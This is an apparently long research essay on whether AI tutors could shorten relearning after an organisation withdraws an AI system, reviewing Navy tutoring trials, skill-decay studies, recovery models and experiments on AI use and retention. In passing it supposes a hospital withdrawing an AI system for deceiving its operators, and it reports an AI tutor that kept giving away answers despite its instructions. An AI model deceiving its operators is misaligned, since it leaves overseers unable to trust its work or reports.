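Fletcher and Morrison report that Digital Tutor graduates outperformed fleet technicians at troubleshooting by 4.19 SD and classroom graduates by 7.98 SD. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 0.3 SD for an hour of AI tutoring in StudentBench, which used the standard deviation of individual people's scores. The Navy figures use the standard deviation of three-person teams' total scores. Adding up dozens of problems evens out much of the variation, so the effect sizes come out larger.

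In their 2012 report, Morrison and Fletcher analysed the same exercise one problem at a time and got effect sizes of 0.85 and 1.13. These can't be compared with StudentBench either, because Morrison and Fletcher divided by the variation in scores from one problem to another.

The best evidence about individuals comes from an earlier assessment, in November 2010. Twenty recruits who had completed the seven weeks of tutoring then available and 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course each worked alone on 15 troubleshooting problems. The tutored recruits averaged 26.6 points out of a possible 75, against 5.7 for the classroom graduates, a difference of 1.86 standard deviations. The effect was very large, although the tutored recruits were far from mastering the job at that stage.

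#### Who took the test

The 12 Digital Tutor graduates in the final assessment came from two classes with 39 graduates in total, 38 of whom took the written test. The 12 scored 1.73 SD higher than the other 26, a gap that random selection would almost never produce. The selection may have favoured strong graduates, or those who knew they would face the full assessment may have studied harder. The classroom graduates in the assessment scored about the same as their classmates.

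This greatly affects the size of the lead. In an analysis that included the classmates, the 12 were 2.93 SD ahead of the classroom graduates in the assessment, while the other 26 were only 1.21 SD ahead. Across all the graduates of each course who took the test, the lead was roughly 1.7 SD. Nobody tested the other 26 on the final troubleshooting exercise. But in the 2010 assessment, recruits who knew more also tended to troubleshoot better, so the results of the final exercise probably overstate what a typical graduate could do.

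The Digital Tutor's lead is unlikely to come from having brighter recruits, because the classroom recruits scored slightly higher on the armed forces' entrance test. Fletcher says recruits were assigned to the two courses at random, though neither of the institute's reports mentions this.

It is harder to tell how good the fleet technicians were. The 2012 report describes them as representative of technicians with their experience, while the 2014 report describes them as the people others on their ships turned to for help. If the 2012 description is right, the Digital Tutor's success is less remarkable.

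#### What the comparison can separate

The Digital Tutor's developer supplied some of the written test's questions, although the institute's specialists and a Navy command checked every question. The troubleshooting problems are less open to suspicion of bias because they came from real ships. But the developers had designed the whole course around such troubleshooting, whereas the last 16 weeks of the classroom course used instructors qualified to prepare people for civilian certificates. Much of the Digital Tutor's advantage may therefore come from a better choice of what to teach.

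Teaching what the job requires is a sensible way to train people, but it makes it harder to know how much the software contributed. A comparison with the recruits who had human tutors helps a little, since they learned much the same content. On the parts of the written test that both groups took, the Digital Tutor graduates averaged 157.8 points and the human-tutored recruits 143.8, a difference that may be due to chance. However, the 12 Digital Tutor graduates were an unusually strong group, so the software may have been somewhat worse than expert human tutors.

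Software for a single occupation can also teach badly, as the Navy's earlier course did. Recruits finished that scripted, self-paced computer course in about ten weeks. In the November 2010 assessment, its graduates averaged 64.5 points on a written test, compared with 145.8 for graduates of the 19-week classroom course and 207.9 for recruits after seven weeks with the Digital Tutor. An organisation would need evidence that its particular program works, as it would with a language model.

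#### Whether anyone has repeated it

The closest thing to a replication is an 18-week version that prepared military veterans for civilian jobs. Of the 100 who started, 97 finished, and nobody left for academic reasons. The students were about 30 on average, and few had any background in information technology. Almost all of those who looked for work in the field found it, at a typical salary of $73,000, normal for technicians with three to five years' experience. Fletcher put the number who looked at 86 in a 2017 research summary, *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise*, but at 77 in the 2018 article.

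The veterans' results are encouraging because these were adults who needed the skill to earn a living. But there was no comparison group, and the veterans' average score on the armed forces' entrance test was at about the 87th percentile, so many of them might have done well on another good course.

The Institute for Defense Analyses was independent of the developer, but DARPA paid for its 2012 report, and Fletcher wrote or co-wrote all these accounts of the program. The evidence would be much stronger if a team with no connection to the program had compared a typical class of graduates with graduates of an equally well-designed human course. Even after generous allowance for these weaknesses, the Digital Tutor's advantage is probably well above the average for AI in the studies Contractor and Reyes pooled.

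### People already in the job

SHERLOCK, a US Air Force program, taught technicians who use a test stand to find faults in aircraft electronics. Fletcher and Morrison, citing work co-written by one of the program's developers, report that 20 to 25 hours of practice improved performance on difficult and rare faults about as much as four years on the job.

This is plausible because a technician may meet a given rare fault only once or twice in four years, while a program can present one rare fault after another. It doesn't follow that 25 hours could replace four years of experience in the rest of the job. Still, staff taking back work from an AI system would need similar practice with rare cases. A hospital, for example, might have few patients with unusual conditions at the time, and it could hardly let someone out of practice learn on them.

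There is therefore decent support for the first half of premise 2, that the gain carries over to occupational skills, when the skill is finding faults in technical systems. Fault-finding suits a tutoring program well because the software can check whether the network or circuit works again. Dose planning shares some of this advantage, since software can calculate the dose a plan would deliver, but judging between two acceptable plans is harder to automate. Work that depends on negotiation or reading people would be harder still.

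None of these studies tested relearning. The fleet technicians would have made good subjects, because Morrison and Fletcher thought some were rusty on topics they had not revisited since their initial training. However, the technicians took only the tests, not the course. Fletcher later suggested that technicians arriving to teach at the Navy school should first complete the full 16-week course. Testing those instructors before and after it would have shown how quickly experienced people could regain lost knowledge.

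### What happened to the Digital Tutor

The Digital Tutor did not lead quickly to similar programs for other occupations. In October 2017 the institute and the US National Academies held a workshop where participants agreed that the technology was ready for wider use. An Air Force general on one panel indicated that her service was assessing digital tutors. Yet in 2018 Fletcher wrote that the best way to move the technology out of the laboratory "remains undetermined".

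Money is probably part of the reason. Fletcher and Morrison point out that an organisation must pay for a tutor before anyone benefits, and that often a different organisation benefits. DARPA had paid from a research budget, and further funding had to come from elsewhere. A program for relearning skills after an AI crisis would be even harder to fund, because the buyer would hope never to need it.

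### Easier to trust, but only if someone has built it

A narrow tutoring program is easier to trust than an older language model because outside experts can examine the rules its developers wrote and the practice problems its experts chose. It also has no aims of its own, so it can't set out to deceive anyone, though someone could tamper with it and its authors could make mistakes.

Inspection would take a lot of work, though, because the Digital Tutor processed hundreds of thousands of data points to interpret what learners were doing, and a hospital's staff could not check them all. They could check the practice cases and expected answers, and ask for the test results of people who had taken the course. They would also need a copy they could run themselves, because the Digital Tutor relied on a central set of servers.

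These programs take a long time to build. An organisation that had just withdrawn its AI system couldn't wait three years for a course, and its best potential tutors might already have retired. The Navy could also spread the cost over about 2,000 recruits a year, whereas a single hospital has a small team of dosimetrists. A professional body or health ministry would be a more realistic sponsor, since one program could serve every hospital that used similar equipment.

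Building such a program should be cheaper now than in 2012. Fletcher and Morrison expected them to need expert programmers as well as subject experts and skilled tutors, and current AI systems could probably do much of the programming. But if people later stopped trusting an AI system that had helped to write the course, they would have reason to doubt the course too. Experts would need to check the content carefully when it was written and record what they had checked.

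Someone would also have to keep the program up to date. The 2012 assessment used Windows XP, which is now obsolete, and a dose-planning course would need changes whenever hospitals replaced their treatment machines. These updates would be an easy expense to cut while nobody was using the skill.

Even a rich sponsor would have to choose which skills to cover. DARPA identified about 40 areas of military training that deserved investment but selected only four, including the Navy course, for research and development. A hospital that had lost a skill no sponsor had chosen would have to rely on an older model, its own manuals, or people who could still do the work.

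## How long relearning takes and how much a tutor could save

The time a tutor could save depends first on how long relearning would take without one. Most of the relevant research is about how quickly people lose skills, and much less of it is about how quickly they regain them.

### How psychologists measure relearning

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, based nearly all of the memory experiments he published in 1885 on savings. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, let some time pass, and then learned the same lists again. As *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* explains, he compared the two learning times:

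savings = (L₁ − L₂) / L₁

Here L₁ is the time he took to learn a list originally and L₂ is the time he took to relearn it. Savings are 0 if relearning takes as long as the original learning, and 1 if he still knows the whole list. Relearning takes a fraction r of the original time, where r is 1 minus savings.

Savings can reveal memory that an ordinary test misses. A dosimetrist who can't recall the steps of a procedure will fail an unaided test, but she may relearn them in a fraction of the time she first needed. A hospital that tests its staff on the day it withdraws its AI system could therefore overestimate how much they have forgotten.

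*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated the experiment with one person, who spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after gaps of between 20 minutes and 31 days. The findings were similar to Ebbinghaus's more than a century earlier, so the method gives consistent results. But memorising lists over a month is very different from training in a profession for a year and then not practising it for five, and the study had only one participant, so any value of r for dose planning is a guess.

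### Which skills fade fastest

Researchers have pooled studies of skill decay since at least Arthur and colleagues' much-cited 1998 meta-analysis. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, summarise such work as showing that physical procedures fade slowly, while knowledge that people never learned thoroughly, such as exam material, fades quickly. This agrees with the finding that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones, which is a problem for hospitals because dose planning is almost entirely cognitive.

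Medical research gives a rough idea of how quickly skills fade. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, found that skill at defibrillation and emergency airway management declines four to six months after training, and skill at keyhole surgery after six to eight months. It also found that skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts for more than a year. Another review, *Surgery and technical skill decay*, found no single timeframe for surgery, because the parts of a surgical skill fade at different rates. The earliest decline it found was at 11 weeks, among medical students doing the harder keyhole tasks.

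Many of these skills fade within months, even though they are partly physical. One likely reason is that most people in these studies were novices or recent graduates, who had not had time to learn the skills thoroughly. Someone who has planned treatments for 15 years should lose the skill more slowly.

It is harder to say how much of a skill people lose. The Australian review cites an earlier review in which practitioners never lost a skill completely, even two years after training. But it also cites a report that orthopaedic trainees who had learned shoulder surgery on a simulator lost the skill entirely after six months without using it.

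In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, researchers retested people a year after a course in surgical stitching. The trainees had kept about 76% of the speed they had gained, 68% of the reduction in errors and 60% of the improvement in quality, though the figure for errors could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 92%.

*The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills* describes a randomised trial in which some people kept practising keyhole stitching after a course and others stopped. Those who stopped had typically taken 611 seconds to do the task before the course and 196 seconds after it. Six months later they took 309 seconds, having lost about a quarter of the speed they had gained. Their score for quality of work, where lower is better, had improved from 34 to 20 but went back up to 30, a loss of about 70% of the improvement.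 The people who kept practising lost neither speed nor quality.

Speed was therefore a poor guide to how much skill people had kept. A hospital that judged its dosimetrists by how quickly they produced plans by hand might put them back on live cases too early.

These percentages do not measure savings. A person who has lost a quarter of her speed may need much less than a quarter of the original course to recover it, because relearning is faster. But she may need more than a quarter, since the last improvements in a skill often take the longest.

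### Whether experienced staff lose skill too

There is little research on how skills decay in people who have done a job for years. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a review of recent studies, found little data on fully qualified physicians. About four in five of the studies it covered measured retention only to evaluate a teaching method.

A study of colonoscopy in Poland followed experienced doctors who had begun to use AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that every doctor in the study had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their hospitals introduced a system that points out adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, but it was available only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after.

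That is a large fall, equivalent to missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom the doctors would previously have found them. However, the study was observational. It compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients may have differed between the periods, or the doctors may have been busier. It also involved only 19 doctors, and Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, says researchers need more studies to confirm the effect.

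Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The study suggests that using AI continuously can make clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully because a program usually looks for her can start again as soon as she knows the program is gone.

In their theory, Margondai and colleagues similarly separate attention to a decision, which can recover within minutes or hours, from underlying competence, which people build and lose over weeks to years. If the colonoscopy result mostly reflected reduced attention, the doctors would need a warning and perhaps a few supervised sessions, but if they had become worse at recognising adenomas, they would need practice with feedback. The published figures can't show which happened, because they cover a period when the doctors still had AI on other days.

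The doctors also still performed every colonoscopy themselves, and the AI only helped them spot growths. A dosimetrist whose software builds the whole plan gets much less practice than they did, so she could lose more skill.

### How an accounting firm took its work back

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study of an accounting firm is the most detailed account of people relearning a job after automation. The firm's software, which did not use AI in the modern sense, handled fixed assets such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. Accountants depreciate these assets, meaning they spread the cost over several years. In Finland, where the firm was based, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation it reports for tax. Someone has to track the difference, because mismatches build up over the years and become hard to trace.

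Accountants typed an asset's price and a depreciation method into the software, which calculated both amounts and filled in a copy of the tax form. They came to trust it completely. The researchers' 2018 paper gives the period of use as more than a decade, but their 2023 paper gives it as seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

In 2015, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the calculations in Excel. The one colleague whose job was to keep everyone's knowledge of the rules up to date left soon afterwards.

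Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the firm's balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the differences in depreciation. The old software had done this automatically, and the accountants hadn't known it needed doing, so they couldn't ask for the function in the new system. One of them told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that they did not always realise what the old system did.

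A tutor suits this kind of gap better than a manual, which helps people who know what to look up. A tutor that knew the whole procedure could have asked the accountants in the first week how they were allocating the differences. But an older language model might not have known the procedure well enough, because the law and the tax agency gave little practical guidance on it and accountants mostly learned it through experience.

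#### How the staff recovered

The firm hired consultants from the old software's supplier, who traced the errors and produced correct reports. The accountants also taught themselves by studying tax law and the program's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. They could still open old client records in the retired program, and they copied its forms into Excel to work out how it had calculated its figures. Managers organised workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals.

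By mid-2017, roughly two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. One said she no longer had to check the instructions all the time.

Two years is worrying, but it doesn't measure how much training the accountants needed. Nobody recorded their hours of study or gave them an unaided test, and the two years include the months before anyone noticed the errors. They were also learning while doing client work. At least one had never done this work by hand, so she was learning it for the first time. The 2018 paper's account of the change is based on interviews with only three people who had used both systems.

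Two things that helped this firm might be missing after an AI crisis. The old software had been accurate, so its records made excellent worked examples. A hospital that had withdrawn an AI system for deceiving its operators would have to check the system's old plans before teaching from them. The firm could also hire the supplier's consultants because few other clients needed them then. If a whole industry lost the same system, every customer would need the same few experts at once.

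### Two theories of recovery

Park and colleagues offer a mathematical model of what happens when people delegate work to AI. It represents human capability as a number, H, between 0 and 1. When the AI has gone and people do everything themselves, their main equation reduces to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

The left side is the rate at which capability grows, and α sets how quickly people learn from practice. ε stands for whatever people can still build on once capability has almost vanished, such as training programs and documentation. Growth is slow at first if H and ε are both small, because in the model people learn new things using what they already know.

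Recovery in the model takes 28.0 time units when ε is 0.25, meant to represent an individual who retains some ability. It takes 77.8 units when ε is 0.01, which represents an institution that has lost the skill almost completely. These results are theoretical, and the units don't correspond to weeks or months. They suggest only that an organisation that has lost almost all of a skill might need nearly three times as long to recover it as one that has kept some of it.

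The model's gloomier conclusions deserve less weight. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to regain it. But in their calculations, making ε 25 times smaller lengthened recovery less than threefold, because recovery speeds up once it begins. They also acknowledge that evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills decay but that the model's structure is untested, including its best-known prediction that human skill collapses once AI capability passes a threshold.

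A tutor could plausibly have the same effect as a larger ε, although the model doesn't include one, because it can explain a procedure when nobody else in the organisation can. Manuals and retired staff could do the same.

Margondai and colleagues are more optimistic about how fast people relearn, but their warning that even fast relearning can come too late still applies. A ten-week course can help an accountant with a tax deadline in three months, but not a pilot whose automation fails in flight. This point hardly needs testing, and it limits the proposal to work that can wait or that someone else can cover in the meantime.

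### A rough estimate of the time saved

A simple formula shows which quantities matter most:

T = T₀ × r × [(1 − s) + s/k]

T is the relearning time with a tutor, and T₀ is the original training time. Relearning without a tutor would take r times T₀. The tutor can speed up only a share of that time, s, which it divides by k. The remaining share, 1 − s, is unchanged.

Suppose the original training took 40 weeks and r is 0.5, so relearning without a tutor takes 20 weeks. Suppose also that a tutor can speed up 40% of that relearning, or eight weeks. The other 12 weeks are unaffected.

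A cautious value for k is 1.28, from a half-hour experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which students with AI gained 32.9 points on a test and students without it gained 25.7. With that speed-up, the eight weeks become 6.25, and relearning takes about 18.3 weeks in total. A more generous value is 2.19, the ratio between the Navy's 35-week classroom course and the 16-week Digital Tutor course. The eight weeks then become about 3.7, and the total is about 15.7 weeks. The total would be at least 12 weeks however fast the tutor taught, because tutoring shortens only the eight weeks.

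The table shows this example and three variations on it, all with 40 weeks of original training.

| Learner and job | Weeks without a tutor | k = 1.28 | k = 2.19 | Instant tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example (r = 0.5, s = 0.4) | 20 | 18.3 | 15.7 | 12 |
| Has kept most of the skill (r = 0.2, s = 0.4) | 8 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Never had the skill (r = 1, s = 0.4) | 40 | 36.5 | 31.3 | 24 |
| Mostly study, little supervised practice (r = 0.5, s = 0.8) | 20 | 16.5 | 11.3 | 4 |

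In the main example, the tutor saves about two to four weeks out of 20. That saving is worthwhile if the tutor is cheap and safe, but it would rarely determine whether a hospital could cope. A dosimetrist who has kept most of her skill saves less than two weeks even with the better tutor, while a colleague who never had the skill saves almost nine.

The table may still overstate how much time a tutor saves experienced people, because it uses the same s for the first three learners. Senior dosimetrists who have only lost speed mainly need practice, so their s could be close to zero. If so, a tutor would save them almost no time, and the savings would go mainly to people learning the skill for the first time.

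### How far to trust the estimate

The values of r and s are invented, and nobody has measured either for dose planning. The table shows how much they matter. With the better tutor, raising s from 0.4 to 0.8 would save the learner in the main example more than four extra weeks, while replacing that tutor with an instant one would save less than four weeks. An organisation could get a real estimate by timing a few of its staff as they relearned part of the job, which would also give them some practice.

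Both values of k were measured, but using them here is a large extrapolation. The figure of 1.28 is correct only if people learn at a steady rate, in which case the students without AI would have needed about 45 minutes to learn what the others learned in 35. But learning tends to slow as people get further into a subject. The students without AI would then have needed more than 45 minutes, and the true speed-up in that half-hour would have been larger than 1.28.

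Extrapolating from half an hour to several months is a bigger problem, and it probably overstates how much time a tutor would save. A tutor may help most at the start, when a learner is confused about basic ideas, and much less in the tenth week, when she mainly needs to practice on more cases. The students were also learning a new topic, whereas someone who is relearning may need only a few reminders, which a manual could supply almost as well.

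The Navy figure is more relevant because it covers whole courses lasting months, but the two courses taught different things and the comparison has the weaknesses described earlier. The formula also applies the ratio of 2.19 to only 40% of the training, even though the ratio already describes a complete course, since the 16 weeks included practice on real software and sessions with instructors. This may be too pessimistic for a job that people can learn almost entirely at a computer. If the whole 20 weeks shrank by the same ratio, relearning would take about nine weeks.

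### What a tutor cannot speed up

The 12-week floor in the main example represents the parts of training that don't depend on explanation. A dosimetrist has to build plans on the hospital's planning system, and she can't do that while colleagues are using it for patients. Someone qualified also has to check her plans until she is reliable.

Supervisors' limited time can by itself determine how long relearning takes. If ten dosimetrists must each complete 50 checked plans, for example, and two senior colleagues can each check five plans a day alongside their other work, the 500 checks take 50 working days, or ten weeks, however quickly the ten learn. A tutor could shorten this only by catching mistakes before the plans reached the senior colleagues, or by preparing people well enough that they needed fewer checked plans.

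Certification can add more time. Regulated professions may require people who have been away from a task to show they are competent before resuming it, and an examining body can test only so many people a month. A regulator might relax its rules in an emergency, but it would then accept less evidence of competence just when many people were out of practice.

Some tasks also come up only at set times. An accountant who relearns how to prepare an annual tax report has to wait a year to do the next one for the same client. Old cases can provide some practice in between, if someone trustworthy has kept the right answers.

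### Many learners and few instructors

The formula describes one person who can start immediately. After a widespread withdrawal, most people would first have to wait for an instructor, and a tutor could save far more time by shortening that wait than by speeding up learning.

Suppose 600 people across a country need the 20-week course, and 20 instructors can each teach ten people at a time. The instructors can teach 200 people per round, so the third and last group finishes in week 60. Now suppose a tutor can teach the eight weeks of study in the main example as fast as an instructor, but no faster. The instructors teach the first group the full course while everyone else does the study with the tutor. The second and third groups then need only 12 weeks each with an instructor, so the last group finishes in week 44 instead of week 60.

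That saves the last group 16 weeks, while the better tutor in the main example saved about four. The pessimistic reading of the formula therefore underestimates how much a tutor could help in a large crisis, as long as instructors are the bottleneck and people can learn the material properly from the tutor.

However, people waiting for an instructor could also read a manual, and they would have time to read it slowly. If they learned the material equally well that way, the last group would still finish in week 44. A tutor's advantage over a manual would then be that it could correct misunderstandings before the instructors had to, leaving the instructors more time for the supervised practice that only they can provide.

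## Whether skills remain once the AI is withdrawn

Saving time on relearning is useful only if people can still do the work after the AI tutor is withdrawn. A trainee who produces good plans with an AI's help may have learned to plan, or may only have learned what to ask the AI. In some experiments, people who had used AI did worse on unaided tests than people who never had it, and in others they did better.

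### One model with two sets of instructions

The best-known case of help that didn't last is a trial by Bastani and colleagues. It involved 839 high-school students in Turkey, according to Contractor and Reyes, who converted its results into standard deviations. Some students practiced with plain GPT-4, and others with a GPT-4 tutor instructed to withhold answers and give hints that teachers had designed. Both tools raised practice scores far above those of students without AI.

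In the exam, the students who had used plain GPT-4 scored 0.19 SD below those who had used no AI. Those who had received hints scored 0.01 SD below the no-AI group, practically no difference.

People usually cite this trial as showing a 17% fall in exam marks, which is the same result as −0.19 SD in different units. The marks of students without AI had a standard deviation of 0.277 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.19 SD is about 5 marks out of 100. Those 5 marks are 17% of the average for students without AI, which must have been only about 31 out of 100. The loss is real, but readers could easily take "17%" to mean a larger one.

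The hints prevented the harm, so the instructions given to a model clearly matter. But learners who got the hints did no better in the exam than people who studied without the tutor, despite a huge lead in practice. A tutor has to leave learners ahead of that group to count as a success, so even the better version failed. A hospital that judged the tutor by practice scores would have wrongly concluded that it worked very well.

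### Losing the AI without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, and about half of them had GPT-5 in a side panel. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so people with the panel could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of them, and the others solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

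The true gap is probably smaller than 17 points. Liu and colleagues left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, because someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. The AI group therefore kept more of its weakest members.

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fractions before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% solved after AI use against 77% without it), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%) and the difference in skipping was clearer (8% against 1%). The harm to performance appeared in all three experiments, but the evidence that people give up more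 easily is a little weaker.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used GPT-5 to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Asking for hints may not explain their higher score, because the remaining 12%, who reported not using the AI at all, solved 89%. Not using the AI can't have taught them more than the comparison group, which had no AI, so they must have been better at fractions or more determined from the start, in ways that three easy questions didn't detect. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

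These experiments are closer to relearning than most, because nearly all adults studied fractions at school. The comparison group saw the correct solution after each mistake, much like someone working through exercises with an answer key. They did better than the people who used GPT-5, one of the strongest language models of its time. However, nobody had instructed the model to teach, and participants had little reason to learn because their pay didn't depend on their answers. The test also followed within minutes, so the effect may fade quickly.

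### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers on something closer to their own work. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could consult GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

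The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The effect size was 0.74 SD. The AI group took about 23 minutes over the tasks and the others about 25, a difference that may be due to chance, so on average the AI group learned less without saving much time. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, and those without AI did better at every level of experience. But all the programmers were new to Trio, so the experiment can't show how experts relearn something they once knew.

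Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
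| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The score for any one row means little, because each row has only two to seven people and everyone chose their own approach. But the difference between the top three rows and the bottom three is large enough to take seriously. Most of the people who used AI thoughtfully only matched the programmers who had no AI, and the exceptions were the two people in the last row.

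### Evidence that the gains can last

Contractor and Reyes ran their own experiment and got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half of the students could use AI, and about two-thirds of those did. Everyone took a test without AI straight afterwards, then another test and a second essay about a week later. The researchers hadn't told them to expect more tests, and almost nobody looked anything up in between.

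Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they still scored 3.9 points higher than the other group, which averaged 50%. The essays they wrote without AI were also better by 0.24 standard deviations. Neither of the later results quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068 for the test and 0.083 for the essay), but both favor the students who had access to AI.

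Some of the first gain may come from cheating. Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the students' lead. Nobody broke the rules in the second session a week later, so the smaller gain measured then is more reliable.

Contractor and Reyes then read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. The 46 students who had used it only to help them understand were 0.34 SD ahead of the comparison group on the first test and 0.24 SD ahead a week later. Seven students had used it only to write for them. Their first essays got by far the highest marks, 1.50 SD above the comparison group's, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were slightly below average. Over the same week, their test scores fell from 0.29 SD above the comparison group to 0.24 SD below.

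This is consistent with delegated work teaching little, but seven people are too few to establish it. It is also uncertain which students only delegated. When the researchers had a language model label the same conversations, it put 18 students in that group. By the hand count, another 20 students had done both. They scored well on the first test and may have kept some of their lead, so a little delegation doesn't necessarily prevent learning.

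A week is a short time over which to test a skill that someone may need for years, and the few other results on retention conflict. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which 69 children learned programming over ten sessions, some with an AI that wrote code. The AI group did much better during the sessions and no better on a test straight afterwards, but it may have been ahead at changing existing code a week later. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse for some time afterwards.

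Ordinary chatbots helped in Contractor and Reyes's experiment and did harm in Liu and colleagues', and the students' motives are a likely reason. Contractor and Reyes told students they were there to learn and entered them in a lottery for $100 prizes, with an extra ticket for every correct answer. Of those who used the AI, 61% used it purely to understand the material. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, where nothing depended on learning, 61% mainly wanted answers. The tasks also differed. An AI can explain a lot to someone reading about gene editing, while an adult working on fractions mostly needs practice.

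### Workers whose AI stopped working

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer-support agents is closer to the situation in a hospital. An AI suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers, and it raised the number of problems they resolved by 15% on average. When the software went down, agents who had worked with it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced, so they seem to have learned something from the suggestions. Contractor and Reyes count the study as consistent with learning.

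That is encouraging, because an outage is a small, unplanned withdrawal of the AI. However, like the doctors in the colonoscopy study, the agents had never stopped doing the job. They chose each reply themselves while seeing a suggested answer, which is a decent way to learn from examples. A dosimetrist, by contrast, sees a finished plan and few of the decisions behind it. Outages also end soon, so they can't show what agents would remember a month after losing the system permanently.

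Autor and colleagues (2026) studied patent lawyers who used an AI to help with drafting. According to Contractor and Reyes, senior lawyers did better when they later worked without the AI, but junior lawyers didn't. A plausible explanation is that a senior lawyer can see why a suggested clause is better than her own and remember the reason, while a junior may simply accept it. If so, experienced dosimetrists could gain more from an AI's worked examples than colleagues who never learned to plan treatments, who would need more explanation and more attempts of their own.

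Other studies of workers have found mixed results. Wiles and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin, found that consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but lost that ability when the AI was withdrawn, and compared the AI to an exoskeleton. But Cruces and colleagues, cited by Contractor and Reyes, found that adults with less education kept some of their improvement on a later task without AI.

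### Who does the difficult part

Most of these results make sense if people learn the steps they carry out themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out what had gone wrong. The gap between the two groups' quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code, which both groups had done plenty of.

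Doing everything by hand isn't necessary, though. The two programmers who had GPT-4o write the code and then questioned it about the result got the highest quiz scores. They still did the thinking that the quiz tested, even though they didn't type the code. For a dosimetrist, the thinking is in choosing the beam angles and deciding how much dose one healthy organ can take to spare another. An AI could fill in forms or fetch old cases and leave all of that thinking to her, but if it proposed the trade-off, she would be back to checking its work.

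Delegation can also reduce learning in parts of the job that the person still does. In Contractor and Reyes's model, reading normally adds to a student's knowledge and improves the essay she has to hand in. Once the AI writes the essay, her knowledge no longer improves it, so she also reads less. The students who only delegated did spend about a third less time reading and searching than those who used AI to understand, although seven people is again a small sample.

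Liu and colleagues suggest two further ways in which easy answers could make people give up. Someone who has watched an AI finish a problem in seconds may start to feel that ten minutes is too long to spend on one. She also gets fewer chances to find out that she could have solved it herself. Their data don't directly support either explanation, but if either is right, staff who have watched software produce complete plans for years might give up on manual planning before they have properly started.

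### Rules for a tutor, and which ones researchers have tested

If people retain what they work out for themselves, a tutor should make learners try before it helps, give hints before answers, and help less as they improve. Learners should also regularly take tests without the tutor. Human instructors have long taught roughly this way, but the evidence that each practice works when an AI uses it is uneven.

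Giving hints before answers is the best-tested rule, because Bastani and colleagues compared it directly with unrestricted use of the same model. Students with hints did 0.18 SD better in the exam than students with plain GPT-4. But the rule doesn't always help. In the Munich trial, step-by-step support taught students no more than unrestricted ChatGPT. The rule is also harder to apply than it sounds. One university instructor interviewed by Li and colleagues had rewritten the AI's instructions several times, and it still gave away answers to the discussion questions. An organisation should therefore have someone try to get answers out of its AI tutor before trainees use it.

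The evidence for making learners try first is more indirect. Most of the instructors in Li and colleagues' trial required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer, but the trial couldn't separate the effects of different designs. Contractor and Reyes report that Kreijkes and colleagues found that pupils who had to take notes while using an AI scored 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher than those who used the same AI without notes. Note-taking keeps learners working, though it isn't the same as attempting a problem.

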